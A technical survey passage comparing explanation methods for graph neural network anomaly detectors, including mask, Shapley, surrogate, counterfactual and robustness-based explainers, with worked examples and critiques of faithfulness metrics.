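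PGExplainer is trained across many nodes so that the detector's predictions on the masked graphs match its original predictions. Explaining a new node then requires a single pass over its edges, which takes $O(|E|)$ time, and Luo and colleagues measured speeds up to 108 times GNNExplainer's. PGExplainer scores only edges. Like GNNExplainer, it explains predicted labels, so it would need a different objective for KAIROS.

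Early evidence for both explainers came largely from artificial graphs with planted patterns, such as five-node "houses" attached to a random network. Node labels depend on the pattern, so a good explanation should highlight the pattern's edges. GNNExplainer beat gradients and attention weights on this test by 17.1% on average.

Wang and colleagues later showed that the gradient method's score depends on how the gradients are converted to the values between 0 and 1 that the test requires. By varying the conversion, they could move the score anywhere from chance to perfect. They also found that PGExplainer and a version of GNNExplainer highlighted the planted patterns even when explaining networks that were early in training and classified poorly. A match with the planted pattern is therefore weak evidence about what a network computed.

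### Searching for subgraphs

An explanation made of separately chosen edges can be a set of scattered pieces. SubgraphX, the method of Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, considers only connected subgraphs. It finds them with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from game-playing programs:

1. Start from the whole receptive field.
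2. Remove one node, and if the graph falls apart, keep the largest piece.
3. Repeat until the subgraph is small enough.
4. Score the result, and use the score to guide the next descent from the top.
5. After a set number of descents (20 in the experiments), return the small subgraph with the highest score.

SubgraphX scores a subgraph by its Shapley value, treating the subgraph as one player and each nearby node as another. Nearby nodes are those close enough for the network's layers to connect them with the subgraph. SubgraphX estimates the value from 100 random sets of the other players. On molecules with about 25 atoms, an explanation took 77.8 seconds on average. It took 865 seconds without the restriction to nearby nodes, and more than ten hours without random sampling.

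GNNExplainer needed 16.2 seconds for the same molecules, and PGExplainer needed 0.02 seconds after 362 seconds of training. SubgraphX had a necessity score of 0.55, about three times as high as the other two. Its running time is harder to justify on larger graphs. Wang and colleagues abandoned SubgraphX for Cora, the citation network, because it needed more than ten minutes per node with its default settings.

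SubgraphX leaves a node out by setting its features to zero and keeping its edges, which is masking at a fixed degree. It keeps the edges because, as Yuan and colleagues note, graph networks are very sensitive to structural changes. In the four-node graph, C's feature is already zero, so C would get an attribution of exactly 0, and the explanation could not show that C's presence holds A's score down.

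Later work has tried to reduce computation and better capture joint effects. Popoola and Sheppard describe FastSHAP, a 2022 method that trains a network to output approximate Shapley values directly, much as PGExplainer trains one to output masks. *ARM-Explainer* (2025), which explains networks trained to find the largest fully connected group in a graph, cites later methods based on interaction indices, mixed-integer programming and substitute graphs that resemble the training data.

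Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, observe that a group of edges can matter far more than the sum of its members. Their example is a molecule's nitro group, which loses its meaning when its bonds are scored separately. Their method, SeeExplainer, first divides the graph into groups around its best-connected nodes, then removes each group and each remaining edge in turn. It keeps the groups and edges whose removal lowers the output more than removing a single edge does on average.

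SeeExplainer takes on the order of $(m+n)\log n$ operations for $n$ nodes and $m$ edges, and has no parameters to train. However, the grouping depends only on the shape of the graph, so two distant events that a detector combines would end up in different groups, and SeeExplainer would never remove them together.

### A surrogate that follows the network's paths

Another approach fits a simpler model, called a surrogate, that imitates the detector near one particular input. Wang and colleagues' surrogate, KEC, rests on a result about networks with ReLU activations, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. For small enough changes to the input, each ReLU stays either on or off. A two-layer network then reduces to

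$$F(X,A) = \Lambda_1\big(\hat A\,\Lambda_0(\hat A X W_0)\,W_1\big)$$

where $X$ contains the node features, $\hat A$ is the normalised table of edges, $W_0$ and $W_1$ are the trained weights, and $\Lambda_0$ and $\Lambda_1$ record which ReLUs are on. The features appear once, so the output is locally linear in them. The edges appear twice, so the output is quadratic in them. With $M$ layers it is a polynomial of degree $M$, and only a single-layer network is locally linear in its edges.

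For example, after the two rounds of averaging at the start of this report, C had a value of 1, of which 0.83 came from B through A. That contribution crosses two edges, so it is proportional to the product of their weights. Masking the message on either edge, or on both, lowers C's value by 0.83. A linear explanation that assigns 0.83 to each edge would predict that masking both lowers it by 1.67.

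The proof treats $\hat A$ itself as the variable. In practice, deleting an edge also changes the neighbour count that normalises the remaining edges, so even one layer of averaging is not linear in its edges, as A's score showed.

KEC therefore uses a surrogate with a separate term for each distance from the node:

$$p = e^{\top}\big[N(A)\,X w_1 + N(A^2)\,X w_2 + \dots + N(A^M)\,X w_M\big]$$

The entries of $A^k$ count the $k$-step walks between two nodes, $N$ normalises them, and $e$ picks out the node under study. To fit the weights $w_k$, the method perturbs the graph many times (200 in the main experiments) and records how the network's output changes. It then uses least squares to make the surrogate's output changes match the network's as closely as possible. The surrogate's gradients give the attributions for nodes and edges.

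The solution requires inverting a matrix with $M \times d$ rows, where $d$ is the number of features per node. A linear surrogate would need a row for every feature of every node and one for every edge. On Cora, KEC took 0.03 seconds per node, while GNNExplainer took 0.50 seconds.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments on Cora, plain gradients predicted the effect of gradual changes to edges well but the effect of deletions poorly. In the test from the previous section, which changed each edge weight by up to 0.5, the squared error in predicting the change in output was 0.0007 for plain gradients and 0.0004 for KEC. When each edge was instead deleted with probability one half, the error was 0.38 for plain gradients and 0.06 for KEC. GNNExplainer's error on deletions was 0.11 when it kept its fractional weights and 0.53 when it discarded the low ones.

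KEC had an advantage because it minimises the same error that the comparison measures, but it did not always have the lowest error. A linear surrogate was better at predicting deletions on the artificial house graphs, with an error of 0.33 against KEC's 0.50. On Cora, plain gradients did better when features and edges changed together, with an error of 0.02 against KEC's 0.10 at the smaller of two perturbation sizes. Wang and colleagues attribute the Cora result to the large number of samples that KEC needs when nodes have many features.

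In an industrial control case study on the water treatment testbed described earlier, KEC traced a false alarm on pump P601 to the spoofed pressure sensor. The detector takes each device's last five readings as input and uses the plant's physical layout as the graph.

In two other attacks, the operators set the flow meter FIT401 to zero, and the detector correctly flagged it both times. Wang and colleagues expected similar explanations for the two alerts because the attacks were the same. The plain gradients differed between the alerts for one group of devices. GNNExplainer marked almost everything as important, and it could not show that a device had lowered the score because its mask weights cannot be negative.

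This evidence consists of pictures of three attacks, which the researchers compared by eye. The explanations also might not need to be similar, because the plant may have been in a different state during the second attack, and a faithful explanation could then differ from the first.

### Gradients through a detector's memory

A detector with memory can react to something that is no longer in the current graph, so its explanations need to identify times as well as nodes and edges. AddGraph, a detector from 2019, is an example. It divides a stream of interactions into successive graphs called snapshots and keeps a state vector for every node. At each snapshot it does three things:

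1. A graph attention layer combines each node's previous state with those of its current neighbours.
2. An attention block computes a weighted average of the node's states over the last few snapshots, called the window.
3. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), which learns how much of the past to keep, merges these results into the node's new state.

The score of an edge depends on the new states of its two endpoints. Nekka, Seba and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Spatial-Temporal Attribution*, add explanations to this detector without retraining it. Their method, X-AddGraph, has a separate formula for current edges, for snapshots $s$ in the window, and for snapshots $k$ steps before the window:

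$$\phi_{uv} = \left|A_{uv}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A_{uv}}\right|, \qquad \phi_s = \frac{a_i[s] + a_j[s]}{2}, \qquad \phi_k = \frac{\lVert \partial f/\partial H^{t-\omega-k}\rVert}{\sum_{k'} \lVert \partial f/\partial H^{t-\omega-k'}\rVert}$$

Here $f$ is the score of the edge between $i$ and $j$, $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the endpoints' attention weights, $H$ contains the state vectors and $\omega$ is the window length. The first formula is gradient times input applied to edges, without the sign, so it can identify an influential connection but not whether that connection raised or lowered the score. The third formula passes gradients back through the GRU and compares their sizes, which requires one backward pass for each earlier snapshot.

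The paper tests the method on messages among 1,899 members of an online student community, with artificial anomalies added. For correctly flagged edges, keeping only the five most important nodes reproduced 100% to 100.1% of the original score on average. This is a sufficiency test, although the paper calls the measure Fidelity+, which usually refers to necessity.

A baseline that uses only the current edges had identical results on all four groups of edges in the test, as expected, since it uses the same formula for those edges. The test was also too easy to show which explanations were good and which were bad. Nodes had 1.75 connections on average in a snapshot, so five nodes often covered the entire neighbourhood, and the explanations for the most confident correct alerts left nothing out.

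The results for earlier snapshots are more informative. Changing the snapshot that X-AddGraph identified moved the score by 0.127 on average, compared with 0.074 for a randomly chosen one. For the most confident correct alerts, the figures were 0.332 and 0.125.

Each group had only ten edges in each of two runs. The study also doesn't compare X-AddGraph with a simple rule, such as always choosing the latest snapshot before the window. X-AddGraph chose that snapshot in two of the three cases the paper describes. A full explanation took 10.1 seconds, compared with 1.65 seconds for the baseline.

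### Whether attention weights are faithful

For the window itself, X-AddGraph uses the attention weights that the detector has already computed. Nekka and colleagues call this "exactly faithful to the model's own internal weighting". This is true of the attention block, since the weights are the coefficients in its average, but the claim does not extend to the edge's score, which is the quantity being explained.

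A past state's contribution to the average depends on its value as well as its weight. If two past states have the values 1 and 5 and the weights 0.6 and 0.4, they contribute 0.6 and 2, so the state with the smaller weight contributes more. The GRU may then suppress part of the average. The latest state in the window also affects the score through the graph attention layer, and the weights do not account for this effect.

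AddGraph also computes the weights for each node without reference to any particular edge, so a node's weights are the same for a message that raises an alert and one that does not. GNNExplainer (2019) makes a similar objection to attention, that an edge has the same attention weight even if it is essential for predicting one node's label and irrelevant for another's.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues tested a related assumption on a language-processing network that multiplies every message by a learned gate. When they removed the messages with unusually low gates, 42% of the total, the network's F1 score fell by 16.1%, so the network still needed messages that had low gates. GraphMask removed at least 84% of the messages in two versions of the same system, and F1 fell by less than 1%.

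AddGraph's attention could still be informative in practice, but the study provides no evidence that it is. The window contains only two snapshots, and Nekka and colleagues report that the trained weights are close to equal. The paper describes a test that replaces the chosen snapshot and measures the change in score, but it gives results only for the test on earlier snapshots.

### Masks on edges and snapshots

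*Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors* (Nekka, Seba and colleagues, 2026) presents X-StrGNN, an explainer from the same research group for the detector StrGNN. To score an edge, StrGNN extracts the neighbourhood of its two endpoints from each of five consecutive snapshots, leaving out the edge. It encodes each neighbourhood as a vector, passes the five vectors through a GRU in order and classifies the result.

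Before their experiments, Nekka and colleagues corrected five defects in the released StrGNN code. The code reported two accuracy measures for normal edges instead of anomalous ones, left the target edge in its own neighbourhood, used different time windows for training and testing, and ran only on Nvidia graphics processors. It also scrambled the time axis by reshaping a table instead of transposing it before passing it to the GRU.

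Suppose the encoder produces two numbers, $a$ and $b$, for each of three snapshots, stored as the rows $(a_1, a_2, a_3)$ and $(b_1, b_2, b_3)$. Transposing gives the GRU the steps $(a_1, b_1)$, $(a_2, b_2)$ and $(a_3, b_3)$. Reshaping gives it $(a_1, a_2)$, $(a_3, b_1)$ and $(b_2, b_3)$, so the second step mixes the third snapshot with the first and contains nothing from the second. A detector can still learn something from such input, but an analyst given an explanation based on step 2 would look at the wrong snapshot.

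X-StrGNN puts a mask $m_{ij}$ on each message and a gate $g_t$ on each snapshot's vector. A layer of the masked detector computes

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = \tanh\!\Big(D^{-1}W^{(\ell)}\Big(h_i^{(\ell-1)} + \sum_{j \in N(i)} m_{ij}\,h_j^{(\ell-1)}\Big)\Big)$$

where $D$ contains the numbers of neighbours in the unmasked graph. This is fixed-degree masking again, so the method cannot credit a neighbour for merely being counted. When all masks and gates are 1, the detector gives its original scores, and the researchers confirmed this to within rounding error. That guarantee means that adding the explainer does no harm to detection, but it has no bearing on whether the explanations are right.

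One shared network predicts the masks and gates, as in PGExplainer. Its training objective has separate terms for sufficiency, the necessity of the chosen edges, and the necessity of the chosen snapshot. Because of the last term, raising the importance of one snapshot lowers that of the others.

### Comparing four strategies on one detector

Nekka and colleagues compared four attribution strategies on the same trained StrGNN and the same student messages, limiting each explanation to 20% of the edges. They also measured the random floor, which is the result for randomly chosen explanations. Any spread reported with a value is the standard deviation over three runs.

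| Strategy | Characterisation | Temporal fidelity | Stability | Milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random floor | 0.201 ± 0.001 | 0.973 ± 0.050 | 0.002 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.340 ± 0.000 | 1.842 ± 0.034 | 0.405 | 1.79 |
| Mask fitted to each edge | 0.383 ± 0.000 | 0.836 ± 0.032 | 0.538 | 178 |
| Shared network, sufficiency only | 0.209 ± 0.016 | 1.081 ± 0.427 | 0.863 | 0.63 |
| X-StrGNN | 0.286 ± 0.078 | 1.601 ± 0.364 | 0.913 | 0.66 |

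Characterisation combines necessity and sufficiency into one number. Temporal fidelity is the drop in the detector's confidence after removing the chosen snapshot, divided by the drop after removing a random one. Stability is the rank correlation between the explanations produced before and after a tiny change to the input.

Plain gradient times input scored higher than X-StrGNN on both measures of faithfulness, with 1.842 against 1.601 for temporal fidelity and 0.340 against 0.286 for characterisation. Nekka and colleagues do not discuss this result. They treat differences of less than two standard deviations as ties, which covers both of these. Even so, the gradient method needs no training and varied far less between runs. X-StrGNN's advertised 268-fold speed advantage is over masks fitted to each edge. It is less than three times as fast as gradients, which could explain all 1,653 test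 edges in about three seconds.

The same rule raises doubts about X-StrGNN's lead over random explanations, because its temporal fidelity is 1.7 of its own standard deviations above theirs and its characterisation only 1.1. The paper does report a clear gain of 0.519 ± 0.226 in temporal fidelity over the version trained for sufficiency alone, which suggests that the snapshot term helped.

Fitting a mask to each edge scored highest on characterisation but below the random baseline on temporal fidelity, so a method can identify the right edges and still identify the wrong time.

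X-StrGNN's clearest advantage is stability, where it scores 0.913 against 0.405 for gradients. An analyst would have little use for an explanation that changes completely after a tiny change in the data. But stability alone is easy to achieve, since an explainer that always gave the same ranking would score a perfect 1. The version trained only for sufficiency scored 0.863 on stability, even though its other two results were close to random.

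Some of X-StrGNN's stability may also come from the explainer itself. When Nekka and colleagues replaced the trained detector with one with random weights, the new explanations still correlated with the old ones (0.272). They attribute this to the explainer's shared network, which keeps what it learned in training when the detector changes.

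## The smallest change that removes an alert

A counterfactual explanation of an alert is a smallest change to the input that would have removed the alert. An attribution divides the score among edges but does not identify such a change. In the four-node graph, cutting A–B lowers A's score from 4 to 1, below the alert threshold of 3, while cutting A–C or A–D raises the score. Cutting A–B is therefore a counterfactual explanation of A's alert.

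The survey *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs* (2023) defines such an explanation as the solution to a minimisation problem. For an alert with score $s$ and threshold $\tau$, the problem is

$$\min_{G'}\ \text{dist}(G, G') \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(G') \le \tau, \quad G' \in \mathcal{P}$$

where $G'$ is the edited graph, dist measures how far it is from the original, and $\mathcal{P}$ contains the graphs that make sense in the domain.

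The smallest change depends on which edits the search may use. Either of two single edits would also clear A's alert: lowering B's feature from 10 to 7, or giving A a fifth node with value 0 as a neighbour, which would make the mean 12/4 = 3.

Many methods only delete edges, which fails when the problem is a missing edge. *ATEX-CF* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that approves a loan if the applicant has an income above 5 and more than three connections. Alice has an income of 6 and three connections, so she needs one more connection, which no deletion can provide. *ATEX-CF* therefore adds and deletes edges, and *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) also changes node features.

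Searching for edges to add resembles an attack on the detector. Zhang and colleagues take their candidate edges from methods designed to make a graph neural network misclassify a node with as few new edges as possible. In the four-node graph, someone who controlled A could clear the alert by linking A to a harmless node, without changing anything about B. To keep the edits realistic, the method penalises abrupt changes in how many neighbours a node has and how densely those neighbours connect to one another.

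### From a search over edges to a mask

A graph with $m$ edges has $2^m$ possible sets of deletions, too many to try unless the graph is very small. *CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2021) instead fits a mask by gradient descent, as GNNExplainer does, but rounds the mask at every step, deleting edges with weights below 0.5, and runs the network on the remaining graph. If the prediction changes, the method saves the deletions unless an earlier step found a smaller set. It then adjusts the mask to reduce a loss, and repeats for up to 500 steps.

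The loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{flip}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}}$$

The flip loss pushes the network away from its original prediction and drops to zero once the prediction changes. The distance loss counts the deleted edges, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two losses. The method recomputes each node's number of neighbours after a deletion, so it can capture the effect that C has on A's score just by being counted as a neighbour.

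Testing the rounded mask in every round keeps the search from settling on weights that remove the alert only before rounding. Suppose the flip loss is the amount by which A's score exceeds 3, and the search rounds the weights only at the end. Gradient descent lowers the weight of A–B, the only edge that raises the score. At a weight of 0.57, the score reaches 3 and the flip loss becomes zero, so gradient descent stops lowering the weight. Rounding then turns 0.57 into 1, which restores both the edge and the alert.

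*RACE* (2026), a method for graphs with several types of edge, uses the mask only to rank the edges. It deletes them in batches, reruns the actual model after each batch, and then restores any edges whose deletion isn't necessary for the new prediction.

On three artificial graphs with planted patterns, Lucic and colleagues changed the prediction for 61% to 93% of nodes by deleting 1.5 to 2.4 edges on average. Deleting the edges that GNNExplainer ranked highest changed the prediction for 10% to 65% of nodes, depending on the graph and the number of edges deleted.

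Counterfactual explainers look for the smallest change but are not guaranteed to find it. Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias (2026) compared several of them on the same tasks in *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks*. In one set of artificial graphs, an exhaustive search of up to two deletions and two additions showed that a single edit was enough to change each prediction. Five published explainers averaged between 4 and 37 edits on the graphs where they succeeded.

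Villia and colleagues also tested subsets of the returned edits and measured the share that leave the prediction unchanged, which should be high if every edit is needed. CF-GNNExplainer scored 0.066 on the citation network Cora. Scores are hard to interpret for very small explanations, since deletions of exactly one edge scored 0.5 on another graph, but 0.066 is so low that it still suggests unnecessary deletions.

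### When either of two edges is enough

Suppose a detector scores each node by the largest error among its edges, as Velox and ORTHRUS do, and raises an alert when the score exceeds 5. A node with edge errors of 6, 6 and 1 scores 6.

| Edge error | Score without this edge | Score with only this edge | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 2.83 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 0.33 |

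Deleting any single edge leaves the score unchanged. The smallest deletion that clears the alert removes both edges with error 6, which lowers the score to 1. The Shapley values come from splitting the score into two parts. All three edges share the first unit equally, which gives them 0.33 each, and the two edges with error 6 share the remaining five units, which adds 2.5 to each.

Calling one of these edges "the cause" of the alert would be arbitrary, since neither qualifies if a cause must be necessary for the alert and both do if it only has to be sufficient. An explainer that looks for a small sufficient set could return only one of them, and the alert would remain after an analyst dealt with that event.

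The two edges have equal Shapley values, but the third edge also has a nonzero value, even though it cannot affect the alert in any combination. That value is correct for the score. If the Shapley values are computed for the alert itself, counted as 1 or 0, they become 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

Scores that sum errors can create the opposite problem. With two errors of 3 and the same threshold of 5, deleting either edge clears the alert. This gives two equally small explanations, and users won't see the second if the method returns only one.

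### Correcting sensor readings

Redundancy may explain a result from industrial sensor networks. In *Counterfactual Explanation for Anomaly Detection using Graph Neural Network*, Shi, Srinivasan and Pashami (2025) study a detector that predicts every sensor's next reading and scores the whole system by the largest normalised error. They test it on SWaT, the water treatment testbed from the earlier sections, and on WADI, a water distribution testbed with 128 sensors.

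Their method changes readings instead of edges. It first selects the sensors with the largest errors, along with some of their neighbours in a graph that the detector learned from the data. Gradient descent then looks for a small change to the selected sensors' readings that makes the detector classify the moment as normal. The share of alerts it cleared depended on how many sensors it could change:

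| Highest-error sensors | Added neighbours | Alerts cleared on SWaT | Alerts cleared on WADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 41.6% | 41.2% |
| 1 | 1 | 96.4% | 41.2% |
| 2 | 0 | 96.8% | 57.6% |
| 2 | 1 | 97.4% | 57.2% |
| 3 | 0 | 95.7% | 59.0% |
| 5 | 0 | 94.3% | 59.0% |

A maximum score would produce the jump from one sensor to two on SWaT if a second sensor were often above the threshold too. The jump could also arise because changing one sensor's readings changes the predictions for others.

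Shi and colleagues argue that choosing sensors through the graph gives better explanations than choosing by error alone, but their evidence is mixed. Two high-error sensors and a neighbour did slightly better than three high-error sensors on SWaT but slightly worse on WADI.

A search that finds no counterfactual does not prove that none exists. In the table's SWaT results, the method cleared fewer alerts when it could change the top five sensors than when it could change only the top two, even though any change to the top two was also available with the top five. The extra failures must therefore come from the optimisation. With no restriction on sensors, the method cleared 90.1% of alerts and altered 77% of the sensors.

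In one SWaT attack, the operators set the flow meter FIT-401 to zero, which switched off pump P-501. The counterfactual raises the readings of both devices. It describes data that the detector would have accepted, but does not show which reading was manipulated and which changed as a result.

### ProvX and the edges behind a security alert

*Cutting the Fuse* (Wu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to provenance graphs. Its system, ProvX, is different from PROVEX, the extension of KAIROS discussed earlier. ProvX takes a piece of a graph that a detector has classified as malicious and returns a short list of edges for an analyst to review and possibly block.

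In their example, a malicious browser extension, *pass_mgr*, launches a program called *gtcache*, which contacts the intruder's server and scans the machine. Deleting some of the surrounding events doesn't remove the alert, but deleting both the extension's interaction with the command shell and its launch of *gtcache* does. The example doesn't show that both deletions are necessary, because none of its failed attempts deletes the launch alone.

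ProvX multiplies the table of edges $A$ by a mask $\sigma(\hat M)$ of weights between 0 and 1 and trains the mask for 200 rounds, with the detector fixed. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,P(\text{malicious} \mid A \odot \sigma(\hat M)) + (1-\alpha)\,\text{BCE}(\sigma(\hat M), A) + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_S$$

The first term, the flip loss, is the probability that the detector still assigns to "malicious". The second, the distance loss, is a cross-entropy that grows as the mask differs more from the original edges.

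The third term fixes the mask in stages. After 120 rounds, ProvX records the weights that have fallen below 0.05 or risen above 0.95. For the remaining 80 rounds, it penalises any change from those recorded values, while the other weights can still change without this penalty. Wu and colleagues introduced this step to stop the mask from oscillating around nodes with many edges. Without it, ProvX flipped a significantly smaller share of alerts.

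ProvX then ranks the edges by how far the mask suppressed them and returns the top $K$. The user chooses $K$, so the list is not necessarily the smallest set that causes the flip. It may include edges that the flip does not need, or too few edges to cause it.

The tests used three recordings from DARPA's Transparent Computing exercises (Cadets, Theia and Trace) and the OpTC dataset, which covers about 1,000 machines. Wu and colleagues cut the graphs into smaller pieces and trained three standard GNNs to classify each piece as benign or malicious. They compared the returned edges with attack labels from earlier work. The ranges below cover the three GNNs:

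| | OpTC | Cadets | Theia | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges returned | 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Share of real attack steps found | 70–82% | 15–31% | 12–29% | 12–33% |
| Share of returned edges that were attack steps | 10–13% | 90–98% | 89–94% | 95–100% |
| Alerts flipped | 19–77% | 39–49% | 32–46% | 35–58% |

The headline recall of over 70% comes from OpTC, where only about one in ten returned edges was a real attack step. In the other three recordings, nearly every returned edge belonged to the attack, but most of the attack was missing from the list. Much of this difference probably comes from how many labelled edges each alert has. Wu and colleagues note that hubs such as web servers have far more interactions than 30 edges can cover.

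ProvX had only a small lead over other explainers in finding attack steps, and sometimes none. On OpTC, its recall with one of the GNNs was 75.7%, compared with 74.9% for GNNExplainer. SubgraphX found slightly more attack steps than ProvX with another GNN. With 30 edges, DepImpact, an older tool that ranks events by statistical weights, found 36% of attack steps in the DARPA exercises, while ProvX found 31%. ProvX's list was slightly more precise, at 98% compared with 95%.

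ProvX had a clearer advantage in flipping alerts, as expected, since it optimises for flips. It flipped 45.74% of alerts on average across all four datasets and three GNNs, so more than half survived the removal of the edges it ranked as most critical. Raising $K$ from 10 to 20 increased the rate on OpTC from 77% to 82% with the best GNN. Wu and colleagues caution against going much further, because removing a large part of any graph will change the prediction. They do not report how often removing ten or thirty random edges would flip an alert.

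Besides deleting edges, the flip test suppresses the features of the nodes at both ends, which can be up to twenty nodes for ten edges. If one of those nodes is a browser process, the test hides information that the detector uses to evaluate all the browser's other events. A flip therefore cannot be attributed to the listed edges alone. It may also happen partly because the edited graph is unlike those in the training data.

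Wu and colleagues acknowledge that flipping the detector's prediction does not prove that blocking the same events on the real machine would be safe, feasible or enough to disrupt the attack. In the Firefox attack, deleting the record of *clean* executing its file might clear an alert, but an intruder who already controlled the browser could launch a different file. Conversely, blocking a crucial step could stop an attack even if redundant evidence kept the alert in place. Wu and colleagues recommend that an analyst review the list of events before anyone acts on it.

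ProvX needs a detector with usable gradients, and training the masks took 12 to 20 minutes on an ordinary processor. Wu and colleagues also reversed the objective to study attacks that the detector had missed because harmless-looking activity had been added. They used ProvX to search for a small structure whose removal would turn the prediction back to "malicious". Retraining on these cases, both with and without the disguise, improved recall on disguised attacks by 22.2%, though they describe this experiment as preliminary.

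### Explanations that survive further changes

A smallest explanation can be fragile. In the example with errors of 6, 6 and 1, if the log had one more event with an error of 6, deleting the first two would no longer clear the alert. System logs can easily gain or lose a few such events without any change in the attack.

*Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) looks for edges whose removal changes the prediction consistently across similar graphs. *Generating Robust Counterfactual Witnesses for Graph Neural Networks* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sets a stricter standard. It defines a set of edges $W$ as a $k$-robust counterfactual witness for a node's label if $W is both sufficient and necessary for that label, and if the label and both properties still hold after edges are added or deleted at any $k$ or fewer node pairs outside $W$.

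The edge A–B is a 1-robust witness for A's alert in the four-node graph. Keeping only A–B gives a score of 10, and deleting it gives 1. There are five other pairs of nodes to check. Deleting A–C gives a score of 6 with A–B and 2 without it, while deleting A–D gives 5 and 0. Adding an edge between any two of B, C and D does not change A's score. The result depends on which nodes exist. If the graph also contained an unconnected node with value 0, linking it to A would lower the score to 3 and clear the alert, so A–B would no longer be a 1-robust witness.

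Checking sufficiency or necessity takes one run of the network. Stability is much harder to check, because a graph of 100 nodes has about 20 billion ways to change three pairs of nodes. Qiu and colleagues prove that verifying a witness is NP-hard and that finding one is co-NP-hard in general, so no efficient algorithm is known for either. They give an efficient procedure for one family of networks, which spread information the way Google's PageRank does, provided each node can undergo only a few changes.

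The RoboGExp algorithm looks for the changes most likely to alter a node's label, adds the affected node pairs to the witness so that no disturbance can change them, and tests the result. If it finds no smaller witness, it returns the entire graph, which trivially satisfies the definition but explains nothing.

In a test on CiteSeer, a network of 3,327 scientific papers, Qiu and colleagues explained the labels of 20 papers while allowing up to 20 changes to the graph:

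| Method | Change in explanation after disturbance | Labels changed by removing it | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboGExp | 0.32 | 79% | 66 |
| CF² | 0.68 | 47% | 132 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 0.72 | 65% | 78 |

The first column measures how many edits separate the explanations before and after the disturbance, relative to their size. CF² optimises for sufficiency and necessity together. RoboGExp's explanations changed less than half as much as the others, but they did not change 100% of the labels, as true witnesses would have. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to papers for which no witness smaller than the full graph exists. The disturbances mainly deleted edges, so the test provides less evidence about added edges, which matter more when an intruder is creating decoys.

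Qiu and colleagues illustrate that case with an invented attack on a script called *breach.sh*. The intruder first floods other targets to distract the defenders, then reaches the script through one of two privileged files. The witness contains both routes and stays the same for decoy paths of up to three steps. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the witness identifies the files defenders must protect. That conclusion assumes the detector has learned how such attacks work, since a witness is stable only with respect to the detector's label. Their experiments included no system logs.

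## What a faithful explanation is and how faithfulness is measured

In the four-node graph, anyone can check an explanation of A's score against the formula that produced it. A trained network has too many parameters for that, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They change the input as the explanation suggests, run the detector again and measure how the explained quantity changes. Most of these tests rely on the same argument about removing parts of the input.

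### The removal argument

Suppose an explainer has picked out a set $S$ of nodes or edges as the reason for an alert. The argument runs:

1. If the detector relied on $S$, removing $S$ lowers the score.
2. Removing $S$ lowered the score.
3. Therefore the detector relied on $S$.

The conclusion does not follow from the two premises, because something else about the removal could have lowered the score. It would follow if the converse of the first premise were also true, that the score falls *only* if the detector relied on $S$. The first premise does support the inference that the detector did not rely on $S$ if the score stays the same, but that inference can fail too.

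The first premise fails when edges are redundant. In the earlier example, where the detector scores a node by its largest edge error, a node with errors of 6, 6 and 1 still scores 6 after losing either high-error edge, although the score came from those edges. Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) warn in *GInX-Eval* of the same effect in trained networks, where accuracy may hold steady as correlated edges are removed, then drop suddenly when the last of them is removed. One remedy is to remove groups of edges as well as single ones. Another is to test sufficiency, since each edge with error 6 reproduces the score by itself.

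A change in the kind of input, called distribution shift, can lower the score even if the detector did not rely on $S$. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) points out that a classifier with few errors can still be wrong about graphs that never occur in practice. Its example is MUTAG, a dataset of molecules, where the accepted explanation for a mutagenic molecule is a nitro group with only two edges. Whole molecules are much larger, so the network was not trained on graphs like this fragment. When Amara and colleagues plotted a network's internal vectors for this dataset, the fragments that explain toxicity lay closer to the non-toxic molecules than to the toxic ones.

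Detectors trained only on benign activity are meant to give unfamiliar graphs higher scores, so the damage done by removing $S$ may raise the score and hide a real fall.

The analyst wants to know how the detector handled the original graph, and the detector's output on a damaged graph, though genuine, does not necessarily show this. Researchers can address the problem by removing less information, replacing it instead of deleting it, or retraining the network on damaged graphs, but each approach has drawbacks.

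Deletion also changes how many neighbours a node has, which is why deleting C raises A's score from 4 to 6. A test of what A would have scored without C should include this effect, but a test of C's feature alone should avoid it by masking C's message instead of deleting C.

A set $S$ can pass a test even if the detector did not rely on every member of $S$, and other sets may pass too. Removing B and C lowers A's score from 4 to 2, even though C was holding the score down. If the explanation is for the alert rather than the score, then B alone, B with C, and B with D all pass both tests, because removing any of these sets clears the alert and keeping only that set preserves it. Preferring the smallest set selects B here, but it does not select a single set in the example with errors of 6, 6 and 1, where either high-error edge is sufficient.

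### The numbers for one explanation

Published evaluations average the necessity score and the sufficiency gap over $N$ explanations. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) and *FlowX* (2022) give the usual forms:

$$\text{Fidelity}^+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \left[f(G_i) - f(G_i \setminus S_i)\right], \qquad \text{Fidelity}^- = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \left[f(G_i) - f(G_{S_i})\right]$$

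Here $f$ is normally the probability of a label. A high Fidelity+ indicates a necessary explanation and a low Fidelity− a sufficient one. The second formula has no absolute value, which matters for anomaly scores, as the explanation {B} shows:

| Explanation of A's score | Necessity score | Signed gap | Absolute gap | Neighbours left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 3 | −6 | 6 | 2 of 3 |
| B and D | 4 | −2 | 2 | 1 of 3 |
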